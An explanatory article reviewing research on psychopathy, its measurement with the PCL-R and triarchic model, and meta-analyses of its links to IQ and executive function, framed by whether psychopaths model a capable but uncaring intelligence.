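# Cognitive competence in psychopathy and whether it models a capable, uncaring intelligence

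## What psychopathy is and what the comparison claims

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulation of other people, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. The medical review *Psychopathy* (2021) classifies its features as affective (emotional), interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial. In 1806 the French physician Philippe Pinel described patients who had episodes of recklessness and aggression while their minds stayed clear. He called the condition *manie sans délire*, or insanity without delirium. The German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced the term "psychopathic" in 1888, according to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a teaching text. The modern concept comes from *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), a book by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley.

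Psychopathy interests people outside psychiatry because it seems to combine a working intellect with a lack of concern for others. This makes the psychopath a useful example in arguments about whether intelligence brings concern for others and, more recently, about how a capable but indifferent artificial agent would act.

### Good intelligence and failed lives

About an eighth of Cleckley's patients at a state hospital in Georgia fit no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*. They passed mental evaluations and talked pleasantly, yet their records were full of theft, lies, lost jobs and broken marriages. Cleckley drew 16 criteria from his case histories. The first is superficial charm and good "intelligence" (the quotation marks are his). Later ones include poor judgment, failure to learn by experience and failure to follow any life plan.

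Cleckley set out the same puzzle in a later encyclopedia article, *Psychopathic Personality*, by drawing up two lists. The first covers what a psychiatrist notices in conversation, such as easy charm, "good technical intelligence" and a talent for drawing up excellent life plans. The second covers what emerges from following the patient's conduct over a long period, including unreliability even where the patient's own welfare is at stake. Planning is on both lists because the patients could describe sensible plans for their future but did not carry them out.

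His example is a woman in her early twenties whose high intelligence showed in formal tests and, for short stretches, in her studies and jobs. She stole things she had no use for. She once left home with a few dollars and a vague notion of marrying a soldier who had not agreed to it, and the police found her two weeks later in a city about a hundred miles away. Her family paid for repeated attempts at training or work. Each time she made a good first impression, showed that she could excel, and then stopped turning up or ran off. She kept giving employers her psychiatrist's name as a reference for her "reliability".

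Cleckley's description of psychopaths as having "good intelligence" is weak evidence that they do, because he chose the 15 detailed cases in *The Mask of Sanity* himself. He was looking for people who reasoned well and lived badly, so he selected partly for intelligence. Nobody rated the 15 cases systematically until *Cleckley's psychopaths* (2016), 75 years after the book came out.

Not everyone Cleckley described ended badly. He also sketched professors, physicians and businessmen with the same traits in a milder or better-contained form. Knowable Magazine's *The psychopathic path to success* retells his case of a businessman who worked hard and seemed normal apart from infidelity, callousness, wild drinking and risk-taking. Most of the harm Cleckley recorded was not physical. Other writers of his time, who studied criminals, emphasized coldness and aggression far more. The instruments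 researchers use today reflect both accounts.

### The checklist

The standard instrument in prisons and forensic hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's description. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files, and gives each of 20 items a 0 (absent), a 1 (present to some degree) or a 2 (clearly present). Totals therefore run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets, and the facets pair up into two factors. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, sets out the usual arrangement:

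| Facet | Factor | What the items cover | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 1 | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | 1 | lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, refusal of responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | 2 | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Antisocial | 2 | poor behavioral control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release, varied crimes | 10 |

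The two remaining items, on promiscuity and on short-lived marriages, count only toward the total.

The manual recommends a cut-off of 30 for a diagnosis. A practiced liar without remorse, whose life is only moderately disordered, can reach it with 16 points on Factor 1, 12 on Factor 2 and 2 from the items outside both factors. A less smooth man with a long criminal record can reach it with 10 on Factor 1 and all 20 on Factor 2. Studies that compare "psychopaths" with "non-psychopaths" put both men in the same group. Since the maximum score on Factor 1 is 16, nobody can reach 30 on charm and callousness alone, and some of the points must come from items that measure how disordered a person's life is.

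The factors overlap only partly. Noba reports that people high on Factor 1 tend toward narcissism, low empathy and aggression as a means to an end. When researchers control for Factor 2, Factor 1 is also associated to some extent with social assertiveness and with low fear and distress. High scores on Factor 2 are associated with impulsiveness, angry aggression and drug or alcohol problems.

Statistical tests mostly point to a continuous scale rather than a natural break between psychopaths and everyone else, and the cut-off is a convention. Some researchers have proposed a cut-off of 25 instead of 30 for European samples, as *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity* notes. Among the young violent offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 15.2% reached 25 and only 4.2% reached 30. On average,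 these men scored 3.2 out of 8 on the affective facet, which includes lack of remorse, but only about 1 out of 8 on the interpersonal facet, which includes superficial charm, so those with little remorse were usually not charming.

Antisocial personality disorder differs from psychopathy, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It entered the American diagnostic manual in 1980 in place of Cleckley's concept. The drafters wanted criteria that clinicians could apply reliably, so they focused on conduct: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then repeated rule-breaking, irresponsibility and aggression in adult life. They mostly left out charm, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. The resulting category is much broader, and only a small subset of the people who qualify for it are above the psychopathy cut-off, as Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) point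 out in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*. Findings about antisocial personality disorder are therefore largely about persistent rule-breakers, many of whom have ordinary feelings for other people.

### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) try to explain why "psychopathy" came to cover both Cleckley's charming patients and the cold criminals other writers described. They split it into three traits. Boldness combines social dominance, emotional resilience and venturesomeness. Meanness is aggressive pursuit of what one wants without regard for others. Disinhibition is a general tendency toward impulse-control problems, including poor planning.

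Questionnaire items make the difference plain. "I'm a born leader" is an item for boldness, "I do not mind if someone I dislike gets hurt" one for meanness, and an admission of having taken money from someone's purse counts toward disinhibition. Under this scheme Cleckley's patients were bold and disinhibited, and the criminals were mean and disinhibited. Disinhibition is common to both pictures. A person high on only one of the three traits would not qualify as psychopathic. (Psychologists dispute whether boldness belongs in the concept at all.)

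The three traits are only loosely connected. *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) reports correlations of about .4 between meanness and disinhibition, about .2 between meanness and boldness, and close to zero between boldness and disinhibition. On the PCL-R, boldness is related mainly to the interpersonal facet, meanness to the affective facet and disinhibition to the lifestyle facet, while all three contribute to the antisocial facet.

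The traits are only loosely correlated, so a person can care very little about others and still control their impulses well. Such people most resemble an able, indifferent agent. But someone who is only mean doesn't meet the definition of psychopathy, and someone who is mean, bold and well controlled is very different from the patients and prisoners on whom psychiatrists based the concept.

### Reading the numbers

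The correlation *r* measures how closely two scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled the available studies and found *r* = −.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would on average score about one IQ point below the mean. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, here about half of one percent.

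Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If one group averages 97 on an IQ test and another averages 100, and the standard deviation is 15, then *d* is 3/15, or 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. With a difference of that size, a random person from the higher group will outscore a random person from the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* can be converted using *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so a correlation of −.07 corresponds to a *d* of about −0.14.

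### Three kinds of competence

"Able" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about clever psychopaths comes from failing to distinguish them. Test intelligence is the reasoning, vocabulary and skill at solving new problems that IQ tests measure in a supervised session of an hour or two. Self-control with planning is the ability to choose a goal, work out the steps and follow them despite temptation. Success in dealing with people means getting others to trust, help or obey. It depends heavily on the period considered, since a person can win trust in an afternoon and lose it permanently within a month.

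Cleckley's young woman had plenty of the first and very little of the second. Her dealings with people started well and went badly afterwards. Another of his patients, a boxer and military veteran he called Max, shows how good the short-term skill can be. Max sculpted religious figures out of chewed bread and gave them to the hospital staff. As The New Republic recounts, he then asked for and got permission to go out and buy paints, a private room as a studio, and finally parole. A researcher who had watched only this negotiation would have called him a gifted strategist, but after his release he promptly got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

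Evidence of one kind of competence therefore does not establish another. Someone with a high IQ score may not be able to sustain a plan for five years, and someone who lies skillfully in an interview may not benefit from lying overall.

### The existence claim and the model claim

People who bring psychopaths into arguments about intelligence usually make one of two claims. The existence claim is that a mind can be capable without caring about others. The model claim is that psychopaths' behavior predicts how a strategically competent, uncaring agent would act.

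One well-documented person who reasons well and has next to no concern for others is enough to establish the existence claim, and a negative average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence doesn't refute it. If the correlation of −.07 is accurate and both traits follow a bell curve, about 13 in 100 people who are two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an IQ above 115, compared with 16 in 100 people overall. But psychopathy is a matter of degree, so high scorers have less concern for others, though perhaps not none. The calculation also covers only the abilities that IQ tests measure. Extending the claim to long-range planning requires cases of such planning, like Cleckley's hard-working businessman, and those are rarer.

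The model claim requires much more, because it is about what typically happens and why. Most high scorers, not just a few striking individuals, would have to be good at planning and at handling people over time. Their conduct would also have to come from their lack of concern, which is hard to establish because people high in meanness tend to be high in disinhibition as well. When such a person cheats a friend, the cause may be indifference to the friend or a failure to think ahead. Only studies that separate the traits can distinguish these causes. The people studied must also not have been selected for failure, which is a concern whenever the sample comes from a prison. Finally, the link between not caring and acting badly would have to hold in an agent without human boredom, anger or desire for status.

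Cleckley's own material fits poorly with the claim that psychopathy models a capable, uncaring intelligence. An uncaring strategist would steal only when it benefited from stealing. Cleckley was struck that his patients stole, lied and ran away for almost nothing, even though doing so lost them what they said they wanted most. He carefully distinguished them from the ordinary purposeful criminal, who works steadily toward goals that anyone can understand and may be quite loyal to his friends. That criminal is a better model of the strategist's planning but a worse model of its lack of caring.

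The existence claim still stands if the model claim fails. That failure would not be very reassuring, because if impulsivity ruins most psychopaths' lives, an agent that cared as little but was not impulsive might do far more damage.

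## Intelligence tests

In a passage quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, Cleckley called the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person" and expected this to show both in psychometric tests and in conversation. Psychologists have since tested the intelligence and measured the psychopathic traits of tens of thousands of people. Single studies disagree, partly because many are small. One with only 13 participants, which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues treated as an outlier, found a correlation of +.47. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones, found average correlations between psychopathy and intelligence at or slightly below zero.

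### Evil geniuses or compensators

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) describes two hypotheses about how exploitative traits relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that gifted people are more likely than others to have an exploitative personality, which would produce a positive correlation between exploitative traits and IQ. Treating people badly can lead to lost friends and retaliation, and a clever person may be better at avoiding these consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people who lack the intellect to succeed in approved ways turn to manipulation instead, which would produce a negative correlation.

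O'Boyle and colleagues tested both on the "Dark Triad", psychologists' term for psychopathy, narcissism (self-admiration and a sense of superiority) and Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation). They pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children because the Dark Triad was meant to describe personality in the general population. The samples therefore consisted largely of students, employees and job applicants. The most common intelligence test was the Wonderlic, a short timed test that employers use.

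The three traits' average correlations with intelligence ranged from −.05 to +.03, and none differed reliably from zero. Even a correlation of −.05 amounts to less than one IQ point per standard deviation of the trait. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that neither hypothesis had support. Too few of the studies they reviewed reported subscale scores for them to analyze subscales separately.

### Adding prisoners and patients

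Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues objected that a review without prisoners leaves out the people for whom Hare designed the PCL-R. Their own meta-analysis covered 94 studies and 46,784 people, including children and adults from prisons, clinics and the general population. Some of the studies examined related psychiatric diagnoses instead of psychopathy. The average correlation between total psychopathy and intelligence was −.07 (105 correlations, 95% CI −.10 to −.04), or about one IQ point lower per standard deviation of psychopathy.

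Adding prisoners turned out to make little difference. The average was −.08 in prisons and similar institutions and −.06 in the community, and the gap between them was well within what chance would produce. So "no relation" in 2013 and "a small negative relation" in 2019 are nearly the same finding. The later analysis simply had enough data to tell −.07 from zero. (Selection can distort correlations within prison samples in other ways, which a later section takes up.)

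*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* applied stricter entry rules in its meta-analysis of 143 studies, drawn from a literature search that ended in April 2019. Both tests in a study had to have a reliability of at least .60. Studies comparing a "psychopathic" group with a "non-psychopathic" one counted only if the groups' PCL-R scores were far apart, normally 30 or above in one group and below 20 in the other. The average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −.075, based on 152 correlations and 34,253 people. The averages for narcissism and Machiavellianism were both about +.02, indistinguishable from zero. Factor 2 had a small negative correlation with IQ, while the interpersonal facet had none.

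The two meta-analyses share many of their studies, so the close match between −.07 and −.075 is partly to be expected. It does show that the average is not very sensitive to the rules for including studies. The strict rules excluded a set of 32 studies in which the correlation with general intelligence averaged −.20, but including them would have moved the overall figure for general intelligence only to −.09. Correcting for measurement error would not reveal a large correlation either. Unreliable tests pull a correlation toward zero, but if every test in the analysis had only just reached a reliability of .60, the correlation between error-free scores would be −.075/.60, or about −.13, which is still only two IQ points per standard deviation.

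One result in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* doesn't fit the average from more than a hundred studies. Seven research teams sent their raw data, which together covered 966 people with an average IQ of 93 and an average PCL-R score of 25. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −.1 within most of these datasets, but −.32 in the combined data, or almost five IQ points per standard deviation of psychopathy. Each study may have covered only a narrow band of psychopathy scores, which shrinks a correlation, and pooling may have restored the full range. But the samples also differed greatly, including juvenile offenders, women prisoners and civilly committed sexual offenders, tested with different instruments. If one group happens to score higher on psychopathy and lower on IQ than another, merging them produces a correlation that exists in neither. Seven samples are too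 few to choose between these explanations, and the average from the larger set of studies is probably the better guide.

The results behind that average varied widely. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimated that 83% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Sex was the only characteristic that clearly mattered. The correlation was −.19 in samples of women, or nearly three IQ points lower per standard deviation of psychopathy, and −.03 in samples of men, which was not reliably different from zero. They suggested that the male samples, many of them from prisons, may vary too little in psychopathy for a weak relation to show, but they called this speculation.

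### Facets that cancel out

A total score combines traits that may have opposite relations to IQ, so Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also looked at the factors and facets separately. The last column of this table converts their averages for overall IQ into points.

| Measure | Correlation with IQ | 95% interval | Correlations pooled | IQ points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | −.07 | −.10 to −.04 | 105 | −1.1 |
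| Factor 1 | +.01 | −.03 to +.04 | 73 | +0.2 |
| Interpersonal facet | +.14 | .00 to +.28 | 11 | +2.1 |
| Affective facet | −.16 | −.27 to −.05 | 12 | −2.4 |
| Factor 2 | −.09 | −.12 to −.06 | 59 | −1.4 |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 | −.17 to +.06 | 11 | −0.8 |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 | −.33 to +.10 | 6 | −1.8 |
| Boldness or fearless dominance | +.15 | +.05 to +.24 | 6 | +2.3 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −.13 | −.20 to −.06 | 14 | −2.0 |

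Factor 1 seems unrelated to IQ, but its two facets correlate with IQ at +.14 and −.16, which nearly cancel when the facets are combined. If two scores count equally toward a total, the total's correlation with IQ is (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√(2 + 2*r*₁₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores' correlations with IQ and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If the interpersonal and affective facets correlate at .40, as they did in a sample of London men described below, the formula gives (.14 − .16)/√2.8, or about −.01, close to the +.01 found in the meta-analysis. The same calculation for all four facets gives −.06 for the total score, against an observed −.07.

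The same figures imply sizable differences in expected IQ between people with different mixes of charm and callousness. Someone one standard deviation above average in both would have an expected IQ of almost exactly 100. Someone equally callous but one standard deviation below average in charm would be expected to score about 92 or 93, and someone with the reverse profile, high in charm and low in callousness, 107 or 108. These last two people have the same Factor 1 score, so a study that reported only factor scores would not distinguish them.

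Those differences depend on the +.14 for the interpersonal facet, which is the least reliable of these figures. It comes from 11 correlations that varied widely, and its interval extends to zero. The interpersonal facet also had a correlation of only −.03 with verbal IQ and +.05 with performance IQ, which measures reasoning with patterns and shapes. Overall IQ combines the two, so a correlation of +.14 with overall IQ would be very surprising if all three figures came from the same people. They come from partly different sets of studies, and differences between those sets may account for the entire +.14. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found no relation between this facet and intelligence.

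The negative figure for the affective facet has held up better. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports PCL-R scores and results from a six-part Wechsler intelligence test for young men in Swedish prisons. The correlations with IQ were +.04 for the interpersonal facet, −.16 for the affective, −.05 for the lifestyle and +.02 for the antisocial. Only the affective correlation was statistically reliable. The total score correlated with IQ at −.05, so the total alone would not have shown the affective facet's association with IQ.

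If the interpersonal facet is unrelated to IQ and the affective facet correlates with it at −.16, Factor 1 as a whole should correlate with IQ at about −.10, but the pooled analysis of 73 correlations did not find this. This may be partly because Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues counted boldness scales toward Factor 1 when a study used a questionnaire instead of the PCL-R. Boldness goes with slightly higher IQ, so including it would raise the average. The exact size of the facet correlations is unsettled, but no pooled result suggests that callous people are brighter than average.

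The PCL-R's affective facet matters more than the total score for the question of a capable, uncaring mind, because it comes closest to measuring not caring. Its relation to IQ is, if anything, slightly negative. The traits that may be positively related to IQ are charm and boldness, and a person can have plenty of both while caring about others.

Charm doesn't seem to reflect unusual verbal intelligence either. Total psychopathy correlated at −.12 with verbal IQ and −.05 with performance IQ, and the interpersonal facet had essentially no correlation with verbal IQ. Narrower tests may show a relationship. Rodriguez and Allen's *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (2025) found that prisoners with higher Factor 1 scores did better on tasks such as producing words quickly. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suspect that the interpersonal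 traits gave Cleckley his impression of good intelligence. He judged partly by listening to his patients talk, and a confident, fluent talker can easily seem more intelligent than tests show.

### Persistent rule-breakers

Antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mostly from conduct, had an average correlation of −.13 with IQ. In a study with equal numbers of people with and without the diagnosis, this would correspond to a gap of about four IQ points. Conduct disorder, the corresponding diagnosis in children and adolescents, had a correlation of −.11.

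Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues' data only weakly support the view they lean toward, that rule-breaking, and not psychopathic personality, goes with lower intelligence. In its favor, criminologists have long known that offenders score below average on IQ tests, and Factor 2 has a more negative correlation with IQ than Factor 1 does. But the difference between −.13 for the disorder and −.07 for psychopathy was not statistically significant, and the handful of studies that reported verbal and performance IQ separately found correlations of −.01 with each. One of their checks also left open the possibility that studies with weaker results for the antisocial diagnoses had gone unpublished. The affective facet, which has no items about crime, had a correlation at least as negative as any other facet's.

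### IQ at eight and psychopathy at 48

Nearly all the studies in the meta-analyses measured IQ and psychopathy at about the same time, often in adults who had already been through expulsions, addiction or prison. This makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A boy who is constantly truant or suspended may have a lower IQ score because he missed schooling that would have raised it.

Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) avoided much of this problem in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* by using a study that has followed 411 boys from a working-class area of London since childhood. At age eight, the boys took a 50-item vocabulary test and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. Forty years later, interviewers rated them on a 12-item screening version of the psychopathy checklist, scored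 from 0 to 24. The 292 men with complete data didn't differ noticeably from the others in childhood test scores, family background or criminal convictions.

The correlation between the combined IQ score at eight and total psychopathy at 48 was −.24. In this sample, boys who scored 15 IQ points lower scored on average about 1.3 points higher on the 24-point checklist four decades later. By facet, the correlations were −.07 for interpersonal traits (not statistically significant), −.19 for affective, −.19 for lifestyle and −.26 for antisocial traits. Kavish and colleagues had predicted a positive correlation for the interpersonal facet based on the 2019 meta-analysis, but did not find one. Controlling for the father's occupation barely changed the results. The vocabulary test predicted psychopathy no better than the matrices test did, which counts against the idea that verbal ability has a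 special role.

A correlation of −.24 is more than three times the meta-analytic average. With 292 people, its 95% interval runs from roughly −.35 to −.13, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap. The correlation is also much stronger than the −.03 that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues reported for men in general. It may matter that these men came from an ordinary neighborhood rather than a prison, so they covered the lower end of the psychopathy scale much more fully.

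For the same reason, the London result is about mild traits. The average score was 3.5 out of 24, and the highest was 17, which is proportionally a little below the PCL-R cut-off of 30 out of 40. The average on the interpersonal facet was half a point out of six, which left little variation for IQ to predict. The study shows that ordinary differences in callousness and impulsiveness in middle age are weakly linked to childhood test scores. It can't settle whether people with full psychopathy differ from others in intelligence, and it doesn't show that low ability causes psychopathic traits, since genes or early family life could affect both.

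### The two hypotheses after the evidence

The evil genius hypothesis requires a positive correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, but the two larger meta-analyses and the London study all found a negative one for total psychopathy. Its best remaining support is the +.14 correlation for the interpersonal facet, which other data have not reproduced. Even if that figure is right, it would mean that charming, manipulative people score only about two IQ points higher per standard deviation of the trait.

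The compensatory hypothesis correctly predicts a negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, but it explains almost none of the variation and predicts the wrong pattern across facets. If people of low ability took up manipulation as a substitute, the interpersonal facet, which covers lying, conning and charm, should have the most negative correlation. Instead, it is the only facet without any sign of a negative correlation. The correlations are more negative for callousness, impulsiveness and crime, which are poor substitutes for intelligence as ways of getting ahead. For Factor 2, at least, a simpler explanation is that people with lower IQs are somewhat more impulsive and aggressive on average, both of which raise checklist scores.

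O'Boyle and colleagues raised the possibility that the relation is curved. Moderate manipulation and callousness might go with above-average intelligence, and very low or very high levels with below-average intelligence, a pattern that a straight-line correlation would miss. In the raw data from *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a straight line accounted for 10.4% of the variation in IQ, and curves that could bend once or twice accounted for 11.2% and 11.3%, so allowing for a curve added almost nothing. It is harder to rule out a mixture, in which some people exploit others because they are clever enough to get away with it, and some because they have few alternatives. The two groups could cancel out in the average, but they would produce an unusually wide spread of IQs among high scorers, which correlations do not measure.

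### What a correlation near zero means

How callous people are is almost unrelated to how well they reason on intelligence tests. This is good evidence that a mind can be capable, in the sense these tests measure, without caring about others.

If the affective facet correlates at −.16 with IQ and both follow a bell curve, people two standard deviations above average on the affective traits would have an average IQ of about 95. About 37 in 100 of them would still score above 100, and about 1 in 100 would score above 130, compared with 2.3 in 100 people overall. A country with 50 million adults would contain several thousand people at least that callous with an IQ above 130. They would be rare mainly because such high levels of either trait are rare. The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same at the extremes, where few people can be tested. It also describes differences among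 humans, who share most of their biology and upbringing, and it can't be extended to minds much more capable than any human's.

The absence of a cognitive deficit does not make psychopaths unusually able, though readers sometimes take it as a sign of hidden talent. Some also reason that psychopaths must be clever because they manipulate others so well. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* rejects that inference because evidence is lacking that psychopaths do manipulate others well. The checklist gives people points for a tendency to manipulate, whether or not they succeed.

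A normal IQ also doesn't show that people high in psychopathy use their ability well. If they did, psychopathic traits should do less damage in the lives of brighter people. The Swedish study of violent offenders tested something close to this, namely whether IQ changed the link between each facet of psychopathy and a man's lifetime record of aggressive and antisocial behavior. IQ made no difference for the affective, lifestyle and antisocial facets. The interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulativeness, went with more aggression among the brighter men, the opposite of what was predicted. But this effect was faint, the statistical model explained less than 3% of the variation, and most of the men scored zero on the facet. All the men were also already in prison for violence, so the study missed anyone who had used his intelligence to stay out of trouble. Earlier studies conflict.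 Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite one in which higher intelligence went with more violent offending among psychopathic people and another that found no relation.

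## Tests of planning, inhibition and working memory

Sticking to a plan depends on executive functions, the mental processes that control goal-directed behavior. Psychologists usually distinguish inhibition (holding back a response), shifting (switching between rules or tasks) and working memory (keeping information in mind while using it), and many add planning. Weak executive function could plausibly explain why Cleckley's patients did not stick to their plans. If most people high in psychopathy had this weakness, they would be poor models of a strategist.

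### What the participants do

In a tower task, the participant rearranges colored balls to match a target pattern. Delfin, Andiné and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, used a computerized version with 12 problems, the hardest requiring five moves. The instructions encourage participants to work out the whole solution before moving a ball. The computer records how long they take to make the first move and how many problems they solve in the fewest moves. The 214 young men in this Swedish study took an average of six seconds to start a five-move problem.

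A go/no-go task tests inhibition. Shapes or letters flash up one at a time, and the participant must press a button for all but one kind. In a version that two groups of American prisoners took, 84% of the 490 trials required a press, so pressing became a habit. The score is the number of times the participant pressed when they should not have. The related stop-signal task is harder because the signal to stop comes after the participant has begun to respond.

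The Stroop task also sets a habit against an instruction. The participant sees color words in ink of a different color, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink's color instead of reading the word. In shifting tests, people often sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A simple test of working memory is to repeat a string of digits backwards.

None of these tasks measures a single ability. A tower puzzle requires working memory as well as planning, and someone who starts moving balls too early will look like a poor planner even if the real problem is weak inhibition.

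### Fifty studies together

*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 5,694 adults from 12 countries. Thirty studies were of offenders and 20 included people from the community. The meta-analysis left out tasks with rewards, punishments or emotional material, on which people high in psychopathy may perform differently.

The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*. Negative values mean that people higher in the trait did worse, and an asterisk marks results that differ reliably from zero.

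| Ability | Total psychopathy | Interpersonal/ affective traits | Lifestyle/ antisocial traits | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | −0.23* | −0.06 | −0.25* | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.29* |
| Inhibition | −0.20* | −0.07 | −0.23* | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29* |
| Planning | −0.50* | −0.12 | −0.44* | +0.09 | −0.11 | −0.46* |
| Shifting | −0.12 | +0.15* | −0.06 | +0.25 | +0.09 | −0.15 |
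| Working memory | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.24* | +0.27* | −0.05 | −0.34* |

The overall deficit of −0.23 (95% CI −0.36 to −0.11) would be about three and a half points on an IQ scale. Inhibition showed a deficit of similar size, and the results for shifting and working memory were compatible with no deficit. Planning showed a larger deficit of −0.50, or seven and a half IQ-scale points, but that figure comes from only 11 studies and has an interval of −0.79 to −0.21. Results varied widely between studies. Deficits were larger in samples with more women, just as the negative correlation between psychopathy and IQ was stronger among women.

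### Small studies with large effects

The planning figure is probably too high. Three of the tower-test studies had 22, 27 and 36 participants. With two groups of 15 people, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.75 to be statistically significant. When researchers and journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published are mostly those that happened to find a large difference, so pooling them exaggerates the average.

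One way to check for publication bias is to plot each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Burghart and colleagues found a lopsided plot for planning and for all tests together. Egger's regression, a test of whether less precise studies report larger effects, confirmed the pattern in both cases. They concluded that the true deficits are likely smaller than −0.50 for planning and −0.23 for all tests together, but they didn't estimate by how much. Unpublished studies are only one possible cause of the lopsided plots. Small studies may also have compared more extreme groups or used tests on which impulsive people do especially badly.

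Planning results do seem to depend on the test used. Many of the studies used the Porteus Maze, in which participants draw a path through a printed maze without entering dead ends. Some scoring versions also penalize crossing lines or lifting the pencil. People can do badly on it through haste or carelessness even if they can work out a route.

### Disinhibited or uncaring

The meta-analysis's separate results for each group of traits are the most relevant to the question of an uncaring strategist. Lifestyle and antisocial traits were associated with worse planning (*d* = −0.44), and the association was weaker for interpersonal and affective traits (−0.12), a statistically significant difference. The contrast was sharper on questionnaires that measure the three triarchic traits or close equivalents. Disinhibition was associated with worse planning (−0.46), while boldness had a slight positive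 association with planning (+0.09) that could easily be due to chance.

Boldness was also associated with better working memory. *Exploring the Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and Adaptive Components of Psychopathic Traits* (Durand, Rutten and Lobbestael) similarly found that people with more of the adaptive traits responded faster on working memory tasks. But bold people may well care about others, so these results are of limited help in understanding a capable, uncaring intelligence.

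Meanness is more relevant to the comparison with an indifferent agent. Burghart and colleagues write that disinhibition "(and meanness)" was consistently associated with deficits, but their estimates for meanness range only from −0.11 for planning to +0.09 for shifting, and none differs reliably from zero. Callous people in these studies seem to have planned about as well as anyone else, though the interval for planning is wide (−0.42 to +0.20).

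The contrast between traits is less secure than it looks, partly because it nearly disappears in studies that used the PCL-R or similar scales. In those studies, Factor 1 was associated with a planning deficit of −0.39 and Factor 2 with one of −0.52. Only three studies reported these figures, and men who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other, so some of the Factor 1 deficit may be due to Factor 2. Still, the claim that only disinhibited people plan badly rests mainly on questionnaires.

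The other is what counted as planning. The disinhibition and boldness figures come from five studies, none of which used a tower test. Four used mazes. In the fifth, *Psychopathy traits are associated with self-report rating of executive functions* (Roth, Giancola and colleagues, 2016), 501 adults rated their own executive functions in everyday life. They make up almost half the people in the five studies. *Self-Report Measures of Executive Function Problems Correlate With Personality* (Buchanan, 2016) found that such ratings correlate with personality and not with performance on executive tests, at least outside clinics. A person who agrees with "I act on impulse" on one questionnaire will probably report poor planning on another, so the two are almost certain to correlate.

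### A tower test for 811 prisoners

The study of verbal fluency in prisoners mentioned in the previous section also included a tower test. It came out too late to be included in the meta-analysis, but its sample of 811 men was more than twice as large as any group of offenders there. The men were in prisons or a secure treatment facility in the United States, and their average PCL-R score was 22.3. The researchers excluded men with an IQ below 65, very poor reading or a psychotic disorder. All the men produced words beginning with a given letter, explained proverbs, and completed a tower test, a Stroop task and a harder Stroop task in which the rule keeps switching.

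None of the four facets reliably predicted performance on the tower test. Together with age, they explained 1.2% of the variation in scores. The men averaged 10.1 on a scale where the average for their age is 10, so as a group they did no worse than the general population.

Each coefficient appears to show how much the score changes per point on a facet, on this scale with a standard deviation of 3. The affective facet had a coefficient of −0.042, so a man with the maximum of 8 points for callousness and lack of remorse would score about a third of a point lower than a man with none, if their ages and other facet scores were the same. The largest coefficient was −0.070, for lifestyle traits, which implies a gap of 0.7 points between men with the lowest and highest possible scores on that facet. Neither coefficient differs reliably from zero.

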